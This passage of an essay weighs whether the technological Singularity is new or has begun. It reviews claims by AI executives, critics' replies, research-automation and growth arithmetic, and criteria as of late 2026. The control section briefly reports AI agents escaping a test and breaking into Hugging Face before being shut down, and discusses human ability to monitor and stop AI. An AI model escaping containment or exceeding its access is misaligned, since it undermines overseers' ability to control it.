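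The grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago shows what this can be like. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, merchants sorted grain into broad grades so that buyers could trade without inspecting it. The owners of the grain elevators, where farmers sold their crops, then mixed poor grain with just enough good grain to qualify for a higher grade. Farmers felt robbed by the owners but found it hard to organise against the system, because it looked technical and the trick was difficult to explain.

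The economist Brad DeLong (2025) makes a similar comparison in *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies*, where he calls markets, bureaucracies and democracies "slow-AI" systems. The claim about the Singularity's dates has changed, though. In 2010 Shalizi thought it had ended in 1918, whereas *AI as Social Technology* says it began with the Industrial Revolution and treats AI as a further stage of the same long process.

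Farrell concludes that people who properly understand this will stop worrying about the Singularity. That doesn't follow, because the people who lived through industrialisation had plenty to worry about, and if one such change has happened, another could.

### Why radical change comes to feel normal

If a Singularity ended in 1918, few people have noticed. Venkatesh Rao's essay *Welcome to the Future Nauseous* (Ribbonfarm, 2012) offers an explanation. Rao thinks that people live in a "manufactured normalcy field", a sense that the present is familiar and unchanging, which designers, institutions and habit maintain for them.

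Rao's main example is air travel. Airlines keep climb rates, banking and acceleration within strict limits, so passengers moving at 500 miles an hour feel only what their ancestors could have felt in a boat or a fast chariot. Fighter pilots and astronauts experience flight more fully, after training for it. A few passengers also experience it, unprepared, when a plane suddenly drops 10,000 feet. Rao concludes that new technology mostly arrives through specialists, while everyone else meets it in a familiar form, such as the web presented as a set of documents or a pocket computer presented as a telephone.

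Rao distinguishes understanding the world well enough to function in it from understanding it well enough to make sense of one's life and explain it. He imagines a telephone call to someone in 3000 BC. The caller could explain that women are now considered the equals of men in many places, but not that people now sequence genes. Rao infers that we can function in our own present but do not understand it.

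This test is too severe. A geneticist who understands gene sequencing would still fail to explain it in one call to someone who has never heard of cells or chemistry, but could teach it to a student over a few years. Rao's conclusion holds for most people who use such technology, but not for everyone.

In Rao's account, it also takes work to keep life feeling normal. Airlines keep flights smooth because frightened passengers would stop buying tickets. Some changes are hard to smooth over. Rao's example is the abundance of food, which most people coped with badly and could not leave to specialists. He thinks the feeling of normality breaks down a couple of times in every lifetime, and that its long stability since the Second World War did not extend to places like Vietnam. People who expect life after a Singularity to feel normal are therefore assuming that someone will still have a reason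 to make it feel normal.

### A life from 1850 to 1930

A woman born in an English village in 1850 who died in London in 1930 would have turned twenty in 1870. DeLong uses that year to divide the century that opened up the possibilities of industry from the century that set its patterns. She would have been 68 when Shalizi's Singularity ended. The table lists some of the changes she would have lived with.

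| Change | What people could foresee in 1850 | Who understood it in 1930 |
|---|---|---|
| Telegraph messages cross the Atlantic (permanently from 1866) | A good deal. Engineers laid a cable under the Channel that August, although it soon failed. | Telegraph engineers |
| Radio broadcasts reach ordinary homes (1920s) | Nothing. James Clerk Maxwell did not predict radio waves until the 1860s. | Physicists and radio engineers |
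| Cholera epidemics end in London (after 1866) | Something. Reformers wanted better drains, mostly because they blamed foul air for disease. | Doctors and, in outline, much of the public |
| Surgeons operate under ether | It was already happening, and had been since 1846. | Nobody knew how ether removed consciousness. |
| Women vote on equal terms with men (1928) | The demand. American campaigners had called for votes for women in 1848. | Anyone who followed politics |
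| World trade collapses after 1929 | That slumps would happen, but not when, or how bad this one would be | Economists, who disagreed about the causes |

The difference between the telegraph and radio illustrates Popper's argument. People could plan for the Atlantic cable because it needed only improvements in engineering that were already under way. Radio depended on physics that nobody knew in 1850, so even the most careful forecaster at that time could not have predicted it.

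People can succeed with a wrong theory. Reformers blamed cholera on bad smells, and the new sewers that removed the smells also removed the germs that caused it. Irving Fisher, one of the best economists in America, was less lucky. In October 1929 he said that share prices seemed to have reached a permanently high plateau, and the market crashed within days.

The woman would have understood very little of this. She could turn on a radio or an electric lamp without knowing how either worked. Some early hotels with electric lighting had to put up notices asking guests not to light the lamps with a match. In principle, she could have found someone to explain most of what she didn't understand, but nobody could have explained ether or the slump to her.

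She is a convenient example for the continuity argument because she lived to be eighty. Using a long life to show that people managed leaves out most of those who didn't, including the roughly one in seven babies born in England around 1850 who died before their first birthday.

### Whether somebody always understood each part

A critic could accept that nobody in 1930 understood everything but argue that somebody understood each thing. People depend on these experts. Keil, Stein and colleagues (2008) write in *Discerning the Division of Cognitive Labor* that adults have a strong sense of who knows what, which they use to consult the right experts and make up for their own ignorance. If machines understood things that no person did, people would have no human expert to ask about them.

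Ether and aspirin are clear exceptions to the claim about the past. Experts' understanding is also less complete than the critic supposes. *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (Keil, 2010) reports the view that scientists may not be very different from laypeople, whose explanations are coarse and full of gaps, and yet science somehow works. *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* (Heck, 2026) argues that scientific explanations are always incomplete because events have so many causes.

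But ether acts in much the same way on each patient, so surgeons could learn from thousands of operations what dose to give and what to watch for, without needing to know why it worked. A machine that makes a different decision in every situation gives people much less of that experience to rely on.

Some AI systems already combine varied behaviour with workings that are hard to understand. *AI as Social Technology* notes that a language model's internal abstractions may not match any human concept. Farrell otherwise stresses how similar the old and new systems are, but he points out that people can usually follow the paper trail of a bureaucratic decision and make a plausible guess at the reasons. He thinks tracing the biases in a language model's output back through its training is far harder.

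People may also fail to notice when no human expert is left. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people tend to believe they know whatever they can easily look up, and that quick answers from AI will make this worse. The critic is therefore wrong about the past, because people have lived with many things they couldn't explain. But the critic is right that there is a difference, because most of those things behaved regularly.

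### Whether change used to be slow enough to learn from

In Jefferson Public Radio's *The Singularity Is Not Near—It's Already Here*, the columnist Scott Dewing writes that the Industrial Revolution took generations, so people had time to adapt, with lamplighters becoming electrical engineers and blacksmiths becoming car mechanics. He writes that AI, by contrast, leaves people no time to work out what is changing.

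Some blacksmiths did, but this generally describes families better than individuals. Britain had roughly 240,000 handloom cotton weavers in the 1820s and only about 40,000 by 1850. Their pay had collapsed, and few of them became engineers. The weavers adapted in the sense that their grandchildren found better work, but that didn't help the weavers themselves. Past changes could also be sudden. Britain entered the First World War less than six weeks after the assassination in Sarajevo in 1914.

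A faster pace of change can still make a difference in kind. Suppose a society needs ten years to absorb a major change, by rewriting laws and retraining workers, and can absorb only one at a time. If a change comes every twelve years, the society finishes absorbing each one before the next arrives. If a change comes every eight years, which is only one and a half times as fast, the society falls further behind for as long as that pace continues. After 40 years, five changes have come and it has absorbed four. After 80 years, ten have come and it has absorbed eight.

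Real societies deal with many changes at once, and AI could help them adapt faster. Nobody knows the actual rates, so the model can't show that people are about to fall behind. But it counts against the claim that faster change is only more of the same, because two societies with a similar pace of change can be in very different positions if one always catches up eventually and the other never does.

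### Whether the unpredictable agents were always human

In 1870 people couldn't be sure what Bismarck would do next, but they knew what sort of thing a Prussian statesman might want. People can guess at the motives of strangers because they share many of them. They would not have that advantage with a machine whose goals were unlike theirs.

The best reply to this is Farrell and Shalizi's comparison with markets and bureaucracies. A fall in the price of grain can ruin a farmer even though no trader wishes the farmer harm. Markets and bureaucracies have tendencies that nobody can trace to what particular people want, and people have learned to live with them. Farrell wrote in 2023 that language models are the same sort of thing, because they are not intelligent and cannot make choices on their own behalf.

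Shalizi (2023) mentions a difference in *On Shoggothim* that weakens this reply. Markets, corporations and states "actually run on human beings", whereas a language model takes in only what human minds have produced. Human beings need food and sleep, and they can refuse to cooperate. On the night of 9 November 1989, East German border guards at the Berlin Wall, facing a huge crowd without clear orders, opened the gates. A state guarded by machines would not depend on its guards' patience or conscience.

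Farmers and doctors have also always dealt with unpredictable things that are not human, such as droughts and epidemics. But these natural forces can't plan, and a drought won't change course because a farmer has dug a well. People in the past had human enemies who could plan, but they never faced something that could plan as well as they could and had no human motives.

The history of markets can't settle whether AI will be like that. *AI as Social Technology* calls it a category error to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making. If that is right, the comparison with older institutions is a good one. However, a system doesn't have to be self-motivated to plan. A system that works out for itself how to reach a user's goal may take steps that neither the user nor its makers would have thought of.

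### People who did not manage

In November 1532 the Inca ruler Atahualpa went to meet Francisco Pizarro in the town of Cajamarca with several thousand attendants, most of them unarmed. He had known about the Spaniards for months and did not think so few could be dangerous. Pizarro had 168 men, with horses and some guns, and captured Atahualpa that evening. Over the next century, war, forced labour and European diseases killed a large part of the population of the Andes.

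The Spaniards did not understand the diseases that were killing people either, but they had much more immunity, as well as steel and horses. So the people who managed often did so because they were less exposed to what they didn't understand, not because they understood their world better in every respect.

People have also failed to cope within their own institutions. *AI as Social Technology* recounts that in China under Mao, provincial statistics systematically exaggerated the harvests. The central authorities took crops based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. Bureaucratic statistics usually let officials act without seeing every field, but these concealed that there were no crops left to take.

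The premise that people managed is therefore false as it stands. A defender could say instead that humanity as a whole has managed, since it has survived every change so far. This record is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, because if an earlier change had killed everyone, nobody would be here to examine it.

The examples of conquered peoples are consistent with the continuity argument's conclusion. The Incas met a power that they could neither foresee nor understand, and it destroyed their state, so that sort of event is not new. But the examples remove the comfort that people usually draw from the argument, because a Singularity could resemble something in history and still be a catastrophe. It would differ from the conquest of Peru if there were no human winners.

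### What the argument establishes

The continuity argument shows that neither unpredictability nor incomplete understanding is enough by itself to set the Singularity apart from the past. The stock market has always been unpredictable, and Hayek's tin buyers and the users of ether acted with incomplete understanding.

The argument leaves open whether something new is coming. Wars were unpredictable long before 1945, and generals often misunderstood the wars they fought, but nuclear weapons were still new because of how much a single bomb could destroy. Nobody would have discovered this by asking whether wars had become harder to predict.

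The argument's force depends on its fourth premise, that the loss of prediction and understanding is what would make the Singularity new. It is nearly decisive against someone who defines the Singularity purely as a limit of prediction, unless they can show that people will be able to foresee much less than they used to. It is weak against Vinge, who treated superhuman intelligence as the essence of the idea and the failure of our models as a consequence. He could agree that people have always lived with uncertainty and still call the Singularity new, because it would be the first time they had lived with anything smarter than themselves.

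## Whether the Singularity has already begun

Vinge said he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030, so claims that it has already begun fit his range. People who have made this claim since June 2025 include the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. They do not all mean the same thing by "Singularity", and some have used the word in different ways from one month to the next.

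### What Altman, Musk and Hassabis have said

Sam Altman's June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* opens with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." By his account, the takeoff had begun before superintelligence existed, though he thought people were close to building it. On 25 July 2026 he went further, saying on the podcast *Relentless* that "we are now, like, in the singularity". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) quotes him as adding that he and his colleagues used to discuss this moment over lunch "in a very not-serious way".

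Musk has made the claim more often than anyone. LaPresse (2026), an Italian news agency, reported on 7 January that he had said on another podcast that "we have entered the technological singularity", which he called a point of no return, similar to an event horizon. Later that month he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of 2026, and would be by 2027 at the latest, according to The Star's *Elon Musk says ‘singularity’ is here* (2026). He therefore thought the Singularity had started before machines were smarter than people, whereas in Vinge's version it starts when machines become smarter.

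Musk's date for the beginning has also moved. Ma's *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk* (2026) reports that by 2 February he was calling a new social network for AI agents the beginning of the singularity. Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’ as Meta AI chief warns* quotes his post of 22 November: "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity." He was replying to a comment about the Riemann hypothesis, and El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that he neither named the model he meant nor gave any specific evidence. If he was right, his Davos forecast had come true five weeks before its deadline, though he was judging his own forecast.

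His record of predictions is poor. In 2024 he predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can, would arrive by 2025, and he then moved the date to 2026 (Electrek, 2026). Someone who keeps postponing the date by a year will eventually be right if AGI ever arrives, so his announcement adds little to the evidence he was reacting to.

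Hassabis was more cautious when he closed Google's developer conference on 19 May 2026 by saying "We're at the foothills of the singularity". He explained a few hours later, in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'* (Albergotti, 2026), that AI agents and coding were starting to work properly and that AI was speeding up parts of science and mathematics. But he also said that by *singularity* he meant "the era that we're in", which contradicts the foothills image because it implies that the singularity has already begun. He was clearer in June, when he said he expected people to realise in ten years that they had been in the foothills at that time (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). That leaves the question to be judged in hindsight, as the neuroscientist Anil Seth also recommends.

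Other executives avoid or reject the word. Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers "the AI exponential", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia has dismissed the talk as "made up", according to The Week. On the same day as Musk's November post, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that superintelligence "is arriving", which puts it slightly in the future.

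Nearly all of these people sell AI or the chips it runs on. Musk made his January claim as xAI closed a $20 billion funding round, and Anthropic went public in the same week that its mathematician announced the Riemann proof (International Business Times, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). These interests are a reason to give little weight to what executives say about their own products, but they don't make the claims false.

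### What Altman counts as takeoff

Altman's essay is the fullest statement of the claim. Fortune (2025) explains that people who work on AI use *takeoff* for the moment when AI begins to improve itself. Altman means something weaker. He writes that existing tools will help people find new scientific insights and build better AI, and he accepts that this differs from a system rewriting its own code without help. He adds that AI's economic value is paying for more data centres, and that robots may soon build other robots.

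On this definition, takeoff could have started decades ago. Engineers have used computers to design computers since at least the 1960s, and nineteenth-century railway companies used their profits to lay more track. Altman presumably thinks the present loop is much stronger, but his examples of a stronger one are conditional. He writes that if researchers can do a decade's work in a year or a month, the rate of progress will be quite different. He expects a loop that would transform the world, but the one he says already exists is ordinary.

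Altman also undermines his essay's opening when he says that progress is "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. As Seth's argument implies, nothing on such a curve could show that we had passed an event horizon.

Altman's remark that "the least-likely part of the work is behind us" offers a possible answer. He means the scientific insights that led to GPT-4 and o3, two of OpenAI's earlier models. On this reading, the threshold was crossed once people had made the discoveries they might have failed to make, whatever the shape of the curve. Progress could have stalled in 2026 for lack of another big idea, but it didn't, so the claim has held up fairly well so far. But it implies only that superintelligence is now likely, not that nobody can prevent it.

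The essay also contains several forecasts.

| Date | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Agents that do real cognitive work have arrived. | He was describing the present. |
| 2026 | Systems that can work out new insights will "likely" arrive. | Correct, by most standards |
| 2027 | Robots that can do tasks in the real world "may" arrive. | The forecast can't fail, because *may* allows either outcome. |
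| 2030 | One person will be able to get far more done than in 2020. | Open, and hard to measure |
| 2030s | People will still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. | Almost certain unless there is a catastrophe |
| 2035 | What people will have discovered is hard even to imagine. | He declines to forecast. |

The forecast for 2026 is the only one that could have failed by now. If by "likely" he meant 75%, his Brier score is 0.06, against 0.25 for someone who said 50%. That is a good result, but it comes from only one forecast, about the products of an industry in which he runs a leading company, and *new insights* is a loose term. The line about families and lakes was also true of people a thousand years ago, so predicting it shows no skill.

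None of this fits the claim that prediction has failed. If people had crossed a limit of prediction by June 2025, Altman should not have been able to foresee the main AI news of 2026, even roughly. Each such forecast that comes true is evidence against their having crossed it. Altman's inability to list the discoveries of 2035 isn't evidence that they had, since by Popper's argument nobody has ever been able to list the next ten years' discoveries.

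*Past the event horizon* makes more sense in Altman's essay as a claim that there is no way back, and he probably didn't mean that prediction had failed. The essay ends by advising people to make sure that AI systems pursue what people collectively want, and then to make superintelligence cheap and widely available. That advice assumes people can still influence where the process goes. They might be able to steer a process they could no longer stop, but Altman gives no argument that they couldn't stop it.

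The technology executive Robert Szczerba, quoted in The Week, thinks Altman may be right that a "gentler singularity" is underway, with AI steadily changing work and research, but he sees no evidence of a runaway process beyond human control. Few of the critics would disagree with Altman if "singularity" meant only this steady change, but they object because the word usually means much more.

### The critics

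Gary Marcus complains that none of the executives has defined the term and that, as far as he knows, only he has asked them to. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, however, write in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) that it has a precise meaning. They credit Vinge with defining it as the point at which machine intelligence exceeds ours and begins to improve itself, so fast that people can no longer predict or control what happens. Vinge's own account was broader, since he also allowed for superhuman minds that were not machines. The word has several clear definitions, and the executives don't say which one they are using.

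Because the claim was undefined, Marcus tested it against several definitions. He argued that the age of abundance has not come and that people can still switch the systems off. Under one of Kurzweil's definitions, people merge with AI through brain implants and become much smarter, which nobody has done. Marcus also thought people could still predict the future about as well as before. Good's definition requires a machine far better than any person at every intellectual task. To test it, Marcus used ten tasks from a bet he had made with the AI researcher Miles Brundage, and by his count current AI could do at most two.

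The events of the following months cast a little doubt on that count. According to Live Science, the tasks include writing screenplays good enough to win an Oscar, drafting persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, and making scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is at least as hard as many Nobel-winning discoveries, although a human mathematician chose the approach, so Marcus might now have to count three, still far short of ten. He also thought that AI would probably not reach superintelligence this decade, a prediction that looks less safe after the November results than it did in the summer.

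Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Live Science that people have been improving their tools with other tools since they worked flint and iron. Programmers have long done the same with compilers, the programs that translate code into instructions for a machine. He accepted that AI was slowly approaching the point where it makes most of the improvements to AI. For example, he said OpenAI had recently worked with Mark Handley of University College London, using AI agents to rewrite the software that moves data around its data centres.

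Crowcroft is right that tools improving tools is not enough to show that the Singularity has begun, which is also the problem with Altman's definition. But a compiler does only one step of the work, and the programmer still has to decide what to build, write it, test it and work out what went wrong. If AI takes over more and more of these steps, at some point the comparison with flint will stop being useful. So the dispute depends on how much of the work people still do, which companies can measure.

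Riemer and Peter object that today's models can't learn while they run, a gap that Bostrom also noted. A model's *weights*, the billions of numbers set during training, are fixed before anyone uses it, so the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were the same afterwards as before. Making a better model takes another training run, with tens of thousands of chips and data that people have selected. AI helps write code and generate training data, but people always have to start the process.

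The fixed weights matter less than this suggests. Good's machine only had to design a better machine, not change itself, and evolution produced people without any animal editing its own genes. A series of frozen models could improve without limit if each one designed and trained the next. Riemer and Peter's other observation, that people start and run the process, is the important one, and it was still true in December 2026. But it reflects how laboratories choose to work as well as what the machines can do, and it could stop being true without any change in how a model learns.

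### Intelligence greater than human

For superhuman intelligence, Vinge's main criterion, the test is whether machines do better than the best people, and in how many fields.

Riemer and Peter doubt that the comparison makes sense, because "there is no single ladder that humans and machines are climbing". For example, they say AI drafts contracts better than nearly everyone but fails at things any child can do. Suppose a machine scores 95 in mathematics and 20 in driving, and a person scores 60 and 90. If both skills count equally, the person averages 75 and the machine 57.5. If mathematics counts for four-fifths, the machine averages 80 and the person 66. The ranking depends on how the skills are weighted, and the scores don't determine the weights.

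The difficulty would disappear if the machine did better at both, because it would then score higher however we weighted them. The lack of a single scale is therefore a good reason to say that machines have not clearly surpassed us yet, but not to think that they never will.

NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reproduces a reply to Musk in which the computer scientist Yann LeCun called today's AI "a rather strange kind of superintelligence." He pointed out that no car can yet drive itself everywhere and in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours and Musk's company has billions of hours of training data. He added that robots can't come close to what an untrained eight-year-old can do, and that cats would be an even harder comparison.

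People replied that the 17-year-old has also had 17 years of training, and that driverless cars already carry paying customers. Both replies are fair, but neither justifies the word *unequivocal*. Good's definition covers every intellectual activity, and the usual definition of superintelligence covers practically all of them, so a few large exceptions are enough to refute Musk's claim. These exceptions don't show that the Singularity hasn't begun, because a machine that could not drive but could design much better AI might still set off an intelligence explosion, and some later machine could learn to drive.

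Critics who rely on what AI can't do also have to keep their examples up to date. Live Science reported that on 24 July the best model scored 30.2% on an ARC Prize Foundation test of learning unfamiliar tasks, on which people score close to 100%. Six weeks later, the foundation reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on its standard setup and 99.9% on a setup with features OpenAI had designed to manage the model's memory. The July score is no longer evidence that machines can't learn as people do, although the newer scores alone don't show that they do.

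Wang drew a narrower conclusion than Musk from the Riemann proof. According to Mint, he took it as a sign that machines now reason better than the best human experts, and thought that a lack of specialised knowledge, infrastructure and experiments held them back in other fields. His conclusion fits the evidence better than Musk's, though it is a lot to infer from mathematics, where a computer can check every step. Alex Turner, an AI researcher formerly of Google DeepMind, said in October that superintelligence could be 12 to 18 months away, NDTV reports.

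### Recursive self-improvement

In August Axios reported that the industry had not yet achieved full recursive self-improvement, because people still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computers. Some researchers were still trying to remove this dependence on people. Lilian Weng had gone to OpenAI to lead work on self-improvement, and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, was leaving to start a company called Discovery Loop, which planned to use its automated research system on its own AI first.

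Anthropic has published the most useful figures. By May 2026 its models were writing about 80% of its new code, which *Is This the Singularity?* cites as a sign that AI may be close to improving itself. But the share of code is a poor measure of this, because researchers also have to decide what to try and interpret the results. In September the company released an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude leads under human supervision, which rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so they need an outside check.

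Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the speed of its research, and simple arithmetic shows why this is compatible with the index. Suppose that AI does a share s of the work in no time at all, and that the rest takes as long as before. Research then goes faster by a factor of

1/(1 − s)

A share of 26% gives a factor of 1.35. A doubling would need a share of 50%, and a tenfold increase 90%. The calculation is crude, because Claude also helps with work that people lead and may do some work that nobody would otherwise have done. But it shows that machines can take over a quarter of the work without much effect on the pace.

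The same formula implies that a small speedup so far could be followed by a much larger one. Going from 0% to 26% automation makes research about a third faster, whereas going from 98% to 99% doubles its speed. If automation continues, most of the acceleration will come at the end, when people hand over the last few tasks. Until then, progress might disappoint anyone who expected each step to bring a similar gain. If people keep some part of the work, such as choosing what is worth doing, that part becomes a bottleneck of the kind Thorstad described.

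Faster progress would not be enough evidence either, because companies have been buying far more chips each year, which would speed up progress even if AI did none of the research. To show that the loop is responsible, someone would have to separate the gains from AI doing research from the gains from hardware, and then show that each round of improvement speeds up the next by more than the increasing difficulty of the problems slows it down. In Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's model, this second condition is met when r is above 1, and the published estimates are consistent with r being above or below 1.

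A paper that 22 researchers published on 28 September treats the decisive step as still to come. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, some tentative extrapolations in the paper suggest that by mid-2028 AI could carry out research projects that take people months. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns* reports that Wang's warning of 22 November also concerned future models that might automate AI research and improve themselves. The people closest to the work mostly describe an early form of the process, and they expect the full form within a few years.

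### Economic growth

William Nordhaus (2021), an economist, gave economists a way to test for a singularity in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, where he defined it as growth of more than 20% a year. At that rate, an economy doubles in less than four years. The world economy has been growing at about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years.

His argument depends on how easily people can replace other things with information and computing. When computing gets cheaper, people buy more of it, but they may spend either more or less on it in total. Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. If the price of computing falls to a tenth and other prices stay the same, the ratio of spending on computing to spending on everything else changes by a factor of

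10^(σ − 1)

Suppose people initially spend 10% of their money on computing. If σ is 1.5, computing replaces other things easily, the ratio of computing to other spending rises by a factor of 3.2, and computing takes about 26% of spending. As computing gets cheaper still, its share of the economy keeps growing, and its rapid progress raises overall growth. If σ is 0.5, people need other things to go with their computing, the ratio falls by the same factor, and computing takes only 3.4% of spending. Computing then matters less and less to growth, which depends on the parts of the economy that improve slowly.

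Nordhaus checked several signs that would show which case we are in, such as whether productivity growth was speeding up, and whether capital owners' share of income and information technology's share of capital were growing. Most of the results were negative, and he concluded that an economic singularity was not near.

He wrote before ChatGPT, so his data can't settle the question for 2026, but his method can be applied to newer data. Research on programming suggests that the slow parts still matter. In a study that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' activity by as much as 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. If this holds elsewhere, a large increase in machine work produces a much smaller increase in output, as it would in an economy with a low σ.

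Total growth could be a misleading sign of the Singularity because it includes investment. ABC News notes that the American economy has come to rely on huge spending on AI. A new data centre adds to a country's output in the year builders finish it, even if nothing useful ever runs there. Productivity that kept speeding up after the building boom slowed would be better evidence that the Singularity has begun.

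Economic growth is also likely to be a late sign. Axios points out that even a rapid intelligence explosion inside the laboratories could take much longer to reach daily life, because companies would have to reorganise and governments would have to learn to deal with it. The absence of 20% growth is therefore strong evidence that AI has not yet transformed the economy, but only weak evidence that the transformation has not started. Judged by economic growth, the industrial revolution, which Shalizi dates to before 1918, has a better claim to being the Singularity than anything in 2026.

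### Control and the possibility of stopping

OpenAI was still able to shut down the AI agents that escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Research director Brian Jackson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that escaping from a test would be only one part of the Singularity. He said the AI would also have to set its own goals and keep itself going, and that neither had happened.

Requiring a system to keep itself running would be a demanding test. A system in a data centre needs electricity, replacement parts and people to install them, and its owners can withdraw all three. But this stops the system only if the owners know that something is wrong and no copies are running beyond their reach. Marcus's argument that people can still switch the systems off therefore depends on how well people monitor them.

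The laboratories have stopped some of their own work, which should not have been possible if the process had escaped human control by July 2026, as some people said. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after another incident, OpenAI said it would pause other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. Later that month, Reuters reported that the company had shelved a model it had planned to release in October.

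It is weaker evidence against the claim that there is no way back. A company that pauses for two weeks and then resumes loses little to its rivals, and nobody has tried a long stop that all the leading companies and governments would have to observe. Competition had not weakened by the autumn. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of the same conjecture almost simultaneously on 23 November. Such a race makes a joint stop harder, but people have stopped races before, and nobody can know that this one is unstoppable until someone has seriously tried to stop it.

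Wang evidently thinks that people still have a choice. According to Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, he wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". But he also criticised the "lazy thinking" in his industry that treats superintelligence as inevitable, and he asked companies to leave what he called the default path. Common Dreams reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has said Congress has "maybe a year" left to act. Both men might be wrong about how much time is left, but their warnings make sense only if people can still change the outcome.

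### Prediction and understanding

Nobody has found a date beyond which all forecasts fail. The forecasting tournaments of 2026 show no general loss of skill, although most of their questions cover only the next few months. On a few slow-moving subjects, people have shown some skill over decades. Forecasts of progress in AI have been much worse, sometimes too early and sometimes too late. VentureBeat reports that on 25 November Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, brought forward a forecast for AI that he had held for nearly twenty years. One forecaster's change of mind is not evidence that forecasting has become impossible, especially when his forecast had needed no revision for so long.

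The case for a loss of understanding is better. The mathematician James Maynard observed that no human yet fully understood the Riemann proof, International Business Times reported on 2 December. So far this looks like a delay, since people have already shortened and partly explained the proof. Another November result is more worrying because only AI readers had judged whether its computer-checked statements mean what the paper says they mean, according to VentureBeat's account of Anthropic's paper on the conjecture that both companies claimed to have proved. Human experts had vetted the statement of the Riemann result beforehand, so people knew what the machine had proved even though they didn't know why it was true. If people also stop vetting the statements, they will have to rely on machines to determine what the results are about. They could still choose to check, and for a result of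 that importance they probably will.

### How each criterion stood in December 2026

| Criterion | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence greater than human | Machines produce some mathematics that the best people had failed to produce, but still do badly at driving everywhere and at much physical work. | Reached in some fields, not in general |
| Recursive self-improvement | Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, under human supervision. Research had not doubled in speed for any sustained period. | An early, partial form |
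| Explosive economic growth | The world economy grows at about 3% a year, far below Nordhaus's 20%. | Not reached |
| Loss of human control | Some systems have escaped from tests. Companies shut them down and paused training. | Serious lapses, but no general loss |
| No way back | No group of companies and governments has attempted a long joint stop. | Untested |
| Failure of prediction | Forecasters keep some skill on many subjects but are often badly wrong about AI. | No general failure |
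| Failure of understanding | People can check some results before they understand them, and explanations follow slowly. | A growing delay, but no proven limit |
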